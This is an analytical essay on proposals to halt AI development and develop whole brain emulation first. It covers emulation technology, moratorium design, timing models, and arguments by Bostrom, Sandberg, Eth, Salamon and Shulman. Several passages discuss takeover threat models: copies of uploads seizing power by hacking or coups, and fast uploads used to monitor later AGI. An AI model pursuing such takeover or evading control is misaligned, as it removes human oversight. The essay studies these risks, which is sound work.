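# Published proposals to halt AI development and pursue brain emulation first

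## What brain emulation and an AI moratorium are, and how they are paired

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind by modeling a particular person's brain on a computer, in enough detail that the model behaves as that person would. A person who exists in this form is called an upload, and making one is called uploading. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, or even faithfully emulated a worm's. An AI moratorium is an enforced halt, either fixed or open-ended in length, to developing artificial intelligence above some level of capability or computing power.

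Since 2008, a small number of writers have considered brain emulation, an idea from neuroscience, together with an AI moratorium, an idea from politics. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that matches people across most cognitive work. If engineers design or train such a system from scratch (de novo AGI), they may not know how to align it, meaning how to make it pursue what they or humanity intend. The writers suggest that perhaps humanity should hold off on building AGI, copy human minds into computers or make people smarter by other means, and leave the problem of AGI to those better-equipped people.

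### From a preserved brain to a running upload

Brain emulation takes three steps: scanning a preserved brain, supplying a functional model, and running the result. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom laid out the programme in a 2008 roadmap, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed developments since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*.

The scan destroys the brain. Technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick, and image every section with an electron microscope, which can resolve single synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. Software traces each neuron from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. A newer method, expansion microscopy, swells the tissue in a gel until light microscopes can resolve synapses. It also shows which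 proteins are at a synapse, information that electron microscopy mostly misses.

Complete connectomes exist for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. The largest human sample scanned at the resolution needed to map a connectome is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, or 0.00007% of the brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully corrected neurons among the 16,000 or so in it. Checking the traced neurons was long the worst bottleneck. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), the forum writer djbinder calculates that checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours at the 3.5 hours per neuron that experts spent on that sample. Better AI tracing has since reduced the cost of checking to about the cost of imaging, so that figure is already out of date.

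To emulate a brain, researchers need both a connectome and a functional model, which describes the rules by which neurons compute and change. The LessWrong forum's topic page *Whole Brain Emulation* gives an older, more optimistic view, that faster processors and finer scans are the only innovations required. The worm is a counterexample. Biologists have had its connectome for nearly forty years, but the most advanced simulation of it, though it moves convincingly, cannot learn and does not copy any individual worm.

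djbinder sorts the missing rules by timescale. How a neuron responds to its inputs over milliseconds is well-established biophysics. How synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours is much less clear, and over days the wiring itself changes. Most existing models leave the slow changes out, so an upload built on them might act plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form a memory. Rules that were slightly wrong would be a subtler problem. Antidepressants, sedatives and lack of sleep all act on this slow machinery, and djbinder's guess is that a badly tuned upload would resemble the original person on long-term drugs: recognisable, with altered moods and altered learning. Anyone who wants uploads because they trust the people being copied should care about this a good deal.

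The rules would come mostly from recordings of living brains, which Zanichelli and colleagues treat as a separate capability. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Recordings of zebrafish larvae come closest, at about 80% of the brain, and in mammals physical limits probably rule out passing 90% for the foreseeable future. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore plan to measure both structure and activity in small animals, learn to predict activity from structure, and then apply that method to scans of larger brains. No one yet knows whether it will carry over from a fly to a person.

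Running the model means stepping it forward in time on a computer while feeding it sights, sounds and bodily signals and passing its outputs to a real or simulated body. In 2024 researchers ran 86 billion simplified neurons, the number in a human brain, on 14,000 graphics processors, roughly 120 times slower than real time. This was a test of hardware, and the wiring could not have been copied from a person's brain because no human connectome existed.

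### What counts as an emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces the same outputs as the original through the same internal causes, at a chosen level of biological detail. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the diarist's style very well, but the diary contains far too little information to determine the brain that wrote it, so the model would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out. An emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

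Several other projects lie between de novo AGI and a full upload, and writers often apply arguments about one to another without saying so. Neuromorphic AI uses the brain's working principles without copying any person. For example, an engineer might build a machine that uses a learning rule from the cortex but has no person's memories or conscience. Partial brain emulation is working software for some parts or principles of the brain, but not a whole person, and it would almost certainly arrive before whole brain emulation.

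A lo-fi emulation is a model of a person or animal learned from behaviour and brain recordings, without a full structural scan. It might come much sooner than a scanned upload, but it shares some of the diary's problem, to a degree that depends on how tightly the recordings constrain the model's internal processes. Under the stricter definition, many lo-fi emulations would count as simulations. Cognitive enhancement is the broad term for making people more intelligent by genetic, electronic or other means. It includes uploading, because an upload could in principle run faster than a biological brain or be modified, but most enhancement leaves people in their bodies and requires no connectome.

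### What a moratorium restricts, and for how long

Governments could restrict training runs, chips or research. A training run is the long computation that produces a model. The law could cap its size, and large runs are hard to hide because they occupy whole data centres. But methods improve, so the same capability needs less computing each year and the cap has to keep falling. Chips are physical objects, so inspectors could register them, track them and license the factories that make them. A ban on research reaches furthest, since it also covers small experiments and new ideas, but it is the hardest to define because the law must specify what counts as trying to build AGI. That may be easier than it sounds, since courts already judge intent in murder trials, but a secret programme would still be difficult to find.

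These choices also affect emulation. djbinder estimates that a single upload would occupy between 10,000 and 40,000 high-end AI chips, so a moratorium that removed such chips would also remove the uploads' hardware unless it made an exception. AI also does much of the tracing in connectomics. A ban on general systems could spare those narrow tools, but djbinder thinks that working out the functional model will need something close to AGI. If that is right, a strict moratorium would delay emulation.

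The proposals differ more in duration than in method. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, proposed a fixed pause, asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, wants an indefinite halt, which may have a condition for ending it. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) expressed hope that governments would agree to hold back frontier AI for a very long time, until the world finds "some realistic path forward". The Future of Life Institute later moved closer to MIRI's position with a letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The letter had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

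With a standing ability to halt, governments and companies build the means of slowing down, such as inspection, agreed thresholds and legal powers, and keep them ready without stopping anything immediately. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies asked for this in the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and they requested American support for an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" it.

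The calls of late 2026 have mostly stayed on this milder side. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, urged slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but said that pacing does not mean halting training. Major developers backed the call and policymakers were divided, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Later that month, the White House's terms to the companies were to press ahead and police themselves, as Basu (2026) summarizes them in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation instead, including a speed limit on AI that improves AI. The legal wait would be 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself,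 according to Parekh (2026) in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

Political interest in slowing AI is far greater in late 2026 than in any earlier year, but the people asking for time do not want it to develop brain emulation. The July statement does not mention emulation, and neither Amodei's three steps of September nor the five legislative principles of November concern it.

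### Why anyone would pair them

The pairing rests on differential technological development, the idea of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that they arrive in a safer order. This idea suits people who doubt that anyone can suppress a technology permanently. For example, a vaccine is much more useful before an epidemic than a year after it, even if both the disease and the vaccine were always going to appear.

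Applied to emulation, the idea comes down to simple arithmetic. Let *A* be the year in which de novo AGI would arrive if nobody intervened, and *E* the year for emulation. Suppose a moratorium delays AGI by *d* years and extra money brings emulation forward by *s* years. Emulation comes first only if

*d* + *s* > *E* − *A*

With invented dates of 2035 for AGI and 2065 for emulation, the gap is thirty years. If generous funding brought emulation forward by ten years, the moratorium would have to last more than twenty. If AI developers also learned something useful from the neuroscience, the AGI date, *A*, would move earlier and the gap would widen.

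Almost everyone who has looked at the question thinks the gap is positive. djbinder, who expects AGI within twenty years and probably within five to ten, sees little chance that emulation will arrive first. The size of the field also suggests a positive gap, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. New money and talent might have a large effect in so small a field, but *s* alone seems unlikely to close the gap, which is why emulation-first proposals need a *d*.

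The same premise also supports a different conclusion. A commenter on the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* argued that uploading and serious cognitive enhancement are many decades off while extremely dangerous AI is perhaps a few years away, so pausing, regulating and stigmatising AI is the better bet. On this view, emulation is a distraction from the moratorium. I think the objection is strong against anyone who offers emulation as a substitute for a halt, but weaker against someone who wants both, because that person can ask what the halt is meant to achieve.

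Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time from the pauses proposed in 2023. In Amodei's view, the models at the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, so a pause would have achieved little. Amodei considers today's models worth studying and thinks a year or two of alignment work on them could greatly reduce the danger. Writers who favour emulation usually doubt that alignment work will progress so quickly. They would use the time to produce people who are better able to solve the problem, or who can safely do some of what others want from AGI. A delay with no purpose is hard to defend for long, because its drawbacks are visible every year and every company and country has a reason to break it.

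### Four questions for any proposal

Anyone who wants to put emulation first has to say, at a minimum:

1. What would stop, and who would stop it? A voluntary promise by three companies and a treaty with inspectors are both "pauses", but only the second could plausibly last for decades.
2. What would speed up, and how soon would it arrive? The answer might be scanned uploads, lo-fi emulations or genetic enhancement, and the length of the moratorium follows from the choice.
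3. Why would emulated people be safer than de novo AGI? The usual answer is that an upload starts out with human values and that its makers can choose whom to copy. djbinder doubts that even a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would stay trustworthy in circumstances so far from ordinary life.
4. What ends the moratorium? It could be a date, a proof of safety, or a decision by the uploads themselves. It could also be collapse, and then it matters how far emulation has got.

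Few authors answer all four questions. *Pacing the Frontier* addresses only part of the first. Zanichelli and colleagues cover the second in great technical detail and deliberately set social questions aside. Neither text was written to propose emulation first, so these omissions are not faults. But citing one text for the halt and another for the uploads does not give a complete plan, because the two parts have to be compatible. The halt may remove chips that emulation research needs, and it has to last longer than that research.

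## Bostrom and Sandberg: whether emulation should come before AI

The oldest of these partial plans is the 2008 roadmap *Whole Brain Emulation*. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote it at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a research group that studied humanity's long-term prospects, to work out whether emulating a human brain was possible and what it would take. They did not ask anyone to stop working on AI, and they left open whether emulation should come before AGI. Bostrom took up that question in *Superintelligence* (2014) but reached no firm answer.

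### The 2008 roadmap

The roadmap came out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that supports emulation research, describes it as a compilation of articles by the participants, edited by Sandberg and Bostrom. The group deliberately avoided economics, ethics and personal identity. Sandberg and Bostrom called the result a first draft and held themselves to computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that anyone designing a technology that does not exist yet should list the assumptions no laboratory has tested and propose experiments to test them.

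The most important assumption is scale separation, the idea that a system's large-scale behaviour can be independent of its finest details. Physicists can predict how a laser's light grows and decays without following every atom, but a model of a turbulent fluid that leaves out the small swirls gets the large ones wrong. If the brain has scale separation at the level of synapses, an emulation can replace each synapse's chemistry with a simple rule for how it passes on signals. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if there is no scale at which the brain's finer details can be left out.

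Because nobody knew how much detail an emulation would need, Bostrom and Sandberg listed eleven levels. At level 1 the program represents whole mental functions as modules, and at level 11 it computes quantum physics. Higher levels require less understanding of what each brain region does but far more computing power. In an informal poll, most workshop participants expected a level between 4 and 6 to be enough. Two hoped a coarser level would work, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

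The table gives the computing estimates for some of these levels. Each date is the year when a million dollars would buy enough processing power to run one human brain in real time. The slower trend comes from the prices of ordinary computers and the faster one from supercomputers.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second | Slower trend | Faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | When each neuron fires, and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
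| 5 | Also ion channels, currents and voltages inside neurons | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6 | Also concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 8 | Also proteins and the states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | 2100 | 2052 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

At level 5, for example, they divide the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, allow 1,000 operations per compartment at each step and take 10,000 steps a second, which comes to 10²² operations a second. A project with a billion dollars could start about 19 years earlier on the slower trend and 11 years earlier on the faster one. They conclude, as a rough estimate, that human emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if level 5 is enough. On the slower trend, only the billion-dollar project would meet that date, and only just (2068 less 19 is 2049).

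The faster trend has already failed, because the hardware test of 2024 used processors worth far more than a million dollars and still fell far short of real time. However, the brain seems to have fewer connections than the roadmap's 10¹⁵. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* puts the count at 170 trillion. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a tenfold change in complexity moves the dates by about five years, so this correction makes them about four years earlier. Zanichelli and colleagues already considered the older roadmaps outdated when they began their review. These dates are for hardware, and a laboratory with enough chips in 2049 would still need a scan and a functional model.

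Sandberg and Bostrom argued that emulation researchers can leave faster computers to the mass market, which already pays for them. The areas that most need support are handling huge numbers of tissue blocks, scanning at high volume, and reading a neuron's function off its image, because hardly anyone else has a reason to fund them. They also warned that a funder can buy more microscopes, but that investment does much less to close gaps in neuroscience. This weakens the hope that generous funding will bring emulation forward by decades, because the functional model is now one of the weakest parts of the programme.

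AI comes up in the roadmap mostly in passing. Sandberg and Bostrom say it might overtake emulation, and their reasons for doing the research include the use of partial results in neuromorphic engineering, including for AI. By 2014 Bostrom was treating this use of partial results as a danger.

### Slow computers as a safeguard

Sandberg, who later chaired a workshop on speeding up emulation, returned to the social questions with the computer scientist Peter Eckersley in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014). They concluded that the risk depends on the order in which the preceding technologies arrive. Broadly, they thought it safer for emulation to come sooner, while processors are slower. If the first upload needs a whole data centre to run, there will be few uploads for some years and people will have time to adjust. If the same breakthrough comes after chips have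 been getting cheaper for decades, whoever makes it could run a very large number of copies almost immediately, or run a few extremely fast.

Their other conclusions were more tentative. It may be safer to scan brains before understanding them fully, because the population of uploads would then be larger from the start. Emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries if computer security is so weak that thieves can easily steal processor time. If owners can protect their processor time, emulation looks comparatively safe, and open research would make it safer still. They leaned towards the second case, and therefore towards open scientific methods and open-source code.

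Sandberg (2014) estimated the spare hardware in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. Sandberg ran the model 100,000 times, each time with random values for the uncertain quantities. In each run, emulation arrived once hardware, scanning, and the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model were all ready. The median arrival date was 2064, assuming emulation arrives at all, and the probability of arrival before 2040 was only 2.4%.

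Sandberg then calculated how many uploads a million dollars could run when uploading first became possible. In runs where hardware was the last requirement to be met, the number was one at most, because there was no spare computing power. Where scanning or neuroscience came last, it was typically up to about a thousand, though a few runs reached billions. Hardware came last in 56% of runs and neuroscience in 35%, but when Sandberg used a different historical record of computer prices, neuroscience came last in 51%. Sandberg advised treating all these results with great caution, since most of the inputs were personal guesses.

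The model shows that parts of the advice conflict. Scanning first and understanding later might produce a larger and more varied group of uploads, as Eckersley and Sandberg hoped. But it also means that neuroscience comes last, and in runs of the model where that happens, the breakthrough can come suddenly, after years of no apparent progress, when a great deal of hardware is already available.

A moratorium could make this worse if it stops AI training but lets chips keep improving. Suppose one upload needs 10,000 high-end chips, the low end of djbinder's estimate, at $30,000 each. The hardware would cost $300 million. On the roadmap's slower trend, prices fall tenfold every 6.4 years, so the same hardware would cost $3,000 after 32 years. Anyone who accepts the argument about slow computers therefore has a reason to restrict chips as well as training runs, even though the uploads would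 need the same chips.

### The order of arrival in *Superintelligence*

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether people who want a safe transition to machine intelligence should promote emulation research. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, outlines the argument, starting with three claimed benefits of emulation. Bostrom has doubts about each.

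The first is that we understand how emulations would perform, because we know how people behave. This holds for a faithful copy, but much less well for a modified one. Engineers can also at least try to design an AI that people can understand.

The second argument for pursuing emulation first is that emulations would inherit human values. Bostrom replies that a copy might need higher fidelity to keep a person's values than to do a person's job, so the first commercially useful emulations could be competent workers with damaged values. People are also often not very nice, so human nature may be a poor template. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* adds that if uploads replaced biological people and turned out not to be conscious, what is most valuable about humanity would be lost. It says there is even a case for holding off on the research that leads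 to uploading, though the medical and other uses of that research probably outweigh the risks in the near term.

The third supposed benefit is a slower take-off, the rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it. Emulations might be faster and more numerous than people without being much cleverer, which would give people longer to respond. Bostrom is not sure that the rise would be slower. A slower rise would make several rival powers more likely to emerge, which Bostrom also counts as bad. According to the reading group's guide, emulation gives an unusual reason to expect abrupt progress, and Sandberg's runs with large amounts of spare hardware show how that could happen.

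Even if all three benefits were real, emulation would not remove the problem of AI. Uploads, or the people who employ them, would probably go on to build de novo AGI, and humanity would then face a second transition. Salamon made the same point in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, calling emulation "not a stable resting point". The path that starts with emulation therefore has two dangerous steps, one more than the path that starts with AI.

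The second step might be easier than it would have been without uploads. Bostrom gives several reasons:

- Uploads would already be fast and numerous when the new AI appeared, so its arrival would be less explosive.
- Controlling an AI is probably easier for minds closer to it in ability.
- If the uploads were smarter than biological people, they would bring the usual advantages of cognitive enhancement to the problem.
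- The group that led in emulation might have a longer lead over its rivals, and could build AI with less interference.

Bostrom thinks emulation first probably makes one of the transitions safer, but whether it lowers the total risk of the two together is unclear.

A push for emulation might instead yield neuromorphic AI first, which Bostrom considers the worst of the three. It would be as messy as a brain, and so hard to align, and it would lack the values that come with copying a person. Bostrom expected neuromorphic AI to come before even a crude emulation, let alone one faithful enough to keep someone's beliefs and personality. Participants in a 2011 workshop shared this worry, and *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* later used it to argue against the field, since researchers have to partly understand the brain before they can copy one.

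Bostrom concludes that promoting emulation looks better to someone who is pessimistic about people solving the control problem and who worries less about neuromorphic AI, a second transition and a world of rival powers. The case also depends on expecting emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time, since otherwise a modest push cannot change which comes first, and on wanting superintelligence to arrive neither very early nor very late.

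The condition about timing is hard to meet. Even in 2014, expert opinion on emulation was sharply split. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. None of the highly cited AI researchers who responded chose emulation, while 46% of participants at AGI conferences did. AI has advanced enormously since then and emulation has not kept up, so AI would arrive well before emulation unless something held it back.

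None of the chapter's points in the guide is a proposal for a moratorium. Bostrom, who coined the term differential technological development, even judges faster progress in computer hardware to be bad on balance, at least for someone who gives full weight to future generations, but that is not a call for governments to halt AI. On emulation, he considers whether to promote it while AI development continues elsewhere.

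### A worked example

This example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much the danger from neuromorphic AI matters. Suppose humanity has a 60% chance of surviving if de novo AGI comes first. If emulation comes first, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving the arrival of uploads and then an 80% chance of surviving the later arrival of AI, for a combined chance of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. If neuromorphic AI comes first, the chance is 40%.

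With no push for emulation, de novo AGI comes first and the chance of survival is 60%. A push would beat de novo AGI, but with probability *q* it produces neuromorphic AI when the funders wanted emulation. The chance of survival with the push is then

0.72(1 − *q*) + 0.40*q* = 0.72 − 0.32*q*

This is more than 0.60 only when *q* is below 0.375. If the push is equally likely to produce either, the chance of survival falls to 0.56 and the funders have done harm, even though emulation is the safest of the three outcomes.

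A moratorium that covered neuromorphic AI as well as de novo AGI would lower *q*, because researchers could still learn the brain's principles but nobody could legally build a powerful system from them. If *q* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the chance of survival would rise from 56% to 68.8%, and the research programme would go from harmful to worth funding. A moratorium that covered only conventional AI training would not lower *q*. It might even raise it, because companies that could no longer train large models would have a reason to hire neuroscientists.

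The example favors the push by assuming that it always produces emulation or neuromorphic AI before de novo AGI arrives. Let *e* be the probability that emulation comes first and *n* the probability that neuromorphic AI does, with de novo AGI taking the rest. The probability of survival is then 0.60 + 0.12*e* − 0.20*n*, so the push raises it only if emulation is more than five-thirds as likely to come first as neuromorphic AI. If de novo AGI is far ahead, *e* and *n* are both tiny and the push barely changes the probability of survival.

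A halt could also raise the 60% chance of surviving de novo AGI. If it lasts long enough to develop emulation, alignment researchers will have the same decades to work. If they raised the chance to 75%, emulation first would be the worse option even with *q* at zero. Their work might also help the uploads' later transition, but anyone who proposes both a halt and emulation first still has to explain why the time is better spent on brains than on alignment.

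### Eth's case for neural probes

Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, reads Bostrom as leaning towards developing de novo AGI before emulation. The argument is that de novo AGI would eventually be more powerful than any upload, so humanity must go through that transition anyway, and going straight to it avoids the added risk of an emulation transition. Eth still thinks it would be better to develop emulation first.

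Eth argues that the 90% in the example should be high and that the 80% should be well above the 60%. The arrival of uploads would be fairly safe because the world already held seven billion human-level minds and none had managed to take it over. Brains also tolerate small errors, and psychologists could screen an upload for antisocial tendencies, which they cannot do for alien software. Fast-thinking uploads of able and ethical people would then do the work on AI, and could also supply far more of the human feedback from which an AI might learn values. If a team like that could not build AGI safely, Eth says, biological people would be even less likely to.

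The argument is weakest on who would be copied. Eth expects a public debate to favour ethical people, but concedes that this may not hold in the economy Robin Hanson describes in *The Age of Em*, where firms copy whoever is most profitable. Hanson expects those workers to be smart, careful and law-abiding, which would help. But he also expects much fiercer competition, and under that pressure firms might treat safeguards as optional.

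To address the danger from neuromorphic AI, Eth proposes nanoscale neural probes, devices that would record activity inside a living brain, across whole circuits and in finer detail than a single cell. Sandberg and Bostrom had hoped to avoid needing them by combining scans of dead tissue with laboratory experiments on neurons. Eth doubts this would work, because much of the brain's processing happens inside cells and at synapses, and may look different in a dish. An emulation needs those details, whereas a neuromorphic engineer could work from general principles and invent the rest. Better probes should therefore help emulation more than neuromorphic AI.

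The probes would also help neuromorphic AI arrive before de novo AGI, which is a problem for the argument. Eth replies that emulation and neuromorphic AI draw on the same science and will probably arrive close together, so a small push can reverse their order, whereas de novo AGI is likely to arrive well before or well after both. The reply seems sound, but if de novo AGI arrives well before both, the probes make no difference. They matter if de novo AGI is late, with or without a moratorium, because the question is then whether emulation or neuromorphic AI comes first. The proposal would therefore do the most good under a halt, which Eth does not propose.

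Eth advises against trying to slow the risky technologies at all. Eth argues that one more person makes a larger difference working on the safeguards, where far fewer people work, and that powerful interests would resist a slowdown. Calls for one might also lead researchers to dismiss all talk of safety as alarmism. And if careful developers held back, careless ones would be left to develop the technologies. This last objection is a good one against voluntary restraint but is weaker against an enforced moratorium, which would also bind careless developers, except those who continued in secret.

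Nine years later, the probes have not been developed. Zanichelli and colleagues plan to infer the activity of larger brains from scans, which is closer to the approach that Eth considered inadequate.

### Bostrom on pausing in 2026

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to timing and comes out against long delays, at least from the point of view of people alive today. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now living will die of something. In the simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 years with it, because medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everybody, then launching at once gives a longer expected life than never launching whenever

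1,400(1 − *x*) > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

In the fuller models, people can wait while safety research lowers *x*. Bostrom assumes that this research goes at a moderate pace until AGI exists, then very fast for some weeks or months once researchers can study the finished system, and then more and more slowly. So the best time to pause is after developers have built AGI and before they release it widely, and in many scenarios the pause should last between a few months and a few years. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some scenarios, it is best to speed up AGI development to reach the fast phase of safety research sooner. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

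Emulation plays no part in this argument. Bostrom mentions mind uploading as one of the more radical ways life might be extended after superintelligence, but says his case does not depend on it. In a footnote, he notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want an open-ended ban, also suggest creating genetically engineered geniuses to guide the eventual transition. But he takes the pace of safety research as given in his models, which do not include a long halt during which smarter people or uploads emerge and speed it up.

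In Bostrom's simplest setting, the worked example favours AI first for people alive today if emulation takes 30 years and *q* is zero. If they have 40 years left on average and a constant yearly risk of death, about 47% of them will still be living after 30 years. The chance that someone alive now reaches the world after superintelligence is then 0.47 × 0.72, or 34%, against 60% if AI comes first without delay. Emulation first is better for that person only if it delays superintelligence by less than about seven years. For someone who cares only whether humanity survives, emulation first is better however long it takes, because the chance of survival is 72% rather than 60%, provided nothing else destroys civilisation in the meantime.

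Bostrom finds longer waits reasonable in some circumstances. For example, if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, it might make sense to put off AGI for 50 years, because most of them would live to see it. Very high initial risk combined with slow progress on safety can also justify a long delay. People who want emulation first believe roughly that about risk and safety, so some of them could accept Bostrom's models and still disagree with him about what to do.

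Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter about AI research, took *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* to mean that a pause might make sense at the very end but would be risky. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In a reply to readers on the forum LessWrong, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom declined to defend the paper's standard, the interests of existing people, as the correct one all things considered. Bostrom had also meant to cover the standard that gives weight to every future generation, on which the case for emulation first largely depends, but the introduction to the forum version leaves that analysis to future work, "which might never get done".

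## Salamon and Shulman: emulation as a platform for building safe AI

Salamon and Carl Shulman treated the pace of safety research as something that fast-thinking uploads could change. Fifteen years later, Bostrom took that pace as given in his models. Salamon and Shulman were both connected with the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that was later renamed MIRI and, after that, began calling for a halt to AI.

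The transcript of their talk is undated, but the talk almost certainly took place on 4 August 2011. AGI-11's *Schedule* (2011) lists Salamon speaking that afternoon on whether emulation can help build safe AGI, followed by Shulman on another safety technique and later by a panel. This matches the transcript, in which Salamon promises to take up one point in "the next talk" and says that Shulman will join the panel. Google hosted AGI-11, a conference for researchers trying to build AGI, in Mountain View, California. The organisers planned mostly ten-minute talks for this session, which may explain why several of the arguments are only a sentence or two long.

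### Why a world of uploads would not last

Salamon gave four reasons why AGI could bring faster change than anything since the Industrial Revolution. Software is easy to copy, so if computers accumulate for years before anyone gets AGI to work, billions of copies could be running soon afterwards. A digital mind can also speed up by moving to faster hardware. Copies of a single mind have fewer disagreements to settle. And an AI that can do AI research could improve itself.

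The first three reasons apply equally to uploads. Salamon counted their human values as an advantage, but showed a picture of marching soldiers as a reminder of where human values can lead.

Salamon then sorted possible futures by whether they would last. The stable ones are extinction, totalitarianism, and the aftermath of a controlled or uncontrolled intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Business as usual and a world of uploads are unstable, so humanity will leave both. Salamon asked whether passing through the world of uploads makes a good ending more likely. Bostrom later framed his two transitions in much the same way.

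The most direct way out is for the uploads to build AGI. At a thousand times human speed, they could complete a twenty-year research programme in about a week. The talk comes closest to a moratorium when Salamon mentions one alternative, that research somehow stops for good, without saying how.

Uploads might also become less human. Salamon compared the brain to spaghetti code, a program so tangled that changing one part tends to break others, so an upload probably could not redesign itself neatly. But evolution improved brains by trial and error, and experimenters could do the same with an upload's biology or education, then copy whichever version worked best onto every available machine. They could also save an upload when it was most productive and restart it from that point whenever it began to feel differently. A dictatorship could use the same method to keep people's goals fixed.

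Copies of one person might seize power, either by outcompeting everyone else or by hacking, and then build powerful AI themselves. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, had already argued that evolutionary pressure on uploads would favour groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. A copy that its owner made this morning and will delete tonight might accept deletion if thousands of near-identical copies will carry on with the same goals. A firm staffed by such copies would probably beat one whose workers resist deletion.

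Shulman thought that these groups' abilities and internal coordination could make them more likely to override human values, but could also help solve global coordination problems. I think both are right, because a group that can bind all its members to a promise could keep a treaty on AI, but could also plan a coup without leaks. Shulman also wrote two shorter pieces on uploads, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff* and *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, both collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

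Even if nobody takes over, competition might erode human values. Salamon cited Bostrom's essay *The Future of Human Evolution*, which considers a world where engineers can produce job skills without the traits that normally come with them. If an upload with no friends and no curiosity does the accounts slightly more cheaply, employers will copy that upload.

### Why uploads might still improve the odds

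Salamon thought the odds were probably better with uploads than without them. The conference abstract *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* lists three reasons.

The first is that psychologists already know a good deal about people. Before the first upload exists, they could work out whom to copy, and others could design institutions in which uploads serve their own interests by behaving well. In the talk, Salamon added that operators could repeatedly restart an upload from the same saved state, test how it responds, and give it a narrow role that suits it. Salamon compared this to the Panopticon, a design for a prison whose inmates never know whether a guard is watching, and acknowledged that moral objections might rule it out. A dictatorship could use the same method, as described earlier, so its safety depends on who controls the saved copies.

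Second, fast uploads running in many copies could keep a closer watch on later, less humanlike AGI.

The third reason is that uploads would do more thinking per unit of computing. Salamon quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky's joke "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Cheaper computers let people get results by brute force without understanding them. For uploads this trend would stop, because they speed up along with their computers. If a computer performs *h* operations per second and an upload runs at *s* times human speed, the upload gets *h*/*s* operations for each second it experiences. Faster chips that double both numbers leave this ratio unchanged. The upload has more time to think about each experiment, which favours theory over brute force.

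This works only if uploads do most of the AI research, because biological developers would still see computers get faster every year. Uploads in a hurry could also buy more machines.

### The lead-time calculation

Salamon's best-known argument begins with an arms race, in which fear of losing tempts everyone to drop safety for speed. Suppose the leader is four years ahead, as the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If the leader gets uploads first, and has enough hardware to run them at a thousand times human speed, its researchers will experience

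4 × 1,000 = 4,000 years

before the runner-up catches up. At a hundred times human speed, they would have 400 years. They could use this time to design more careful safety measures than anyone could manage in four.

The calculation assumes a great deal of spare hardware. At the speed of the 2024 hardware test, an upload would experience only about 12 days during a four-year lead. Eckersley and Sandberg, by contrast, hoped uploads would arrive while computers were slow, so that society had time to adjust. Anyone who wants both benefits has to explain how the leader would get extremely fast uploads while everyone else has few or none.

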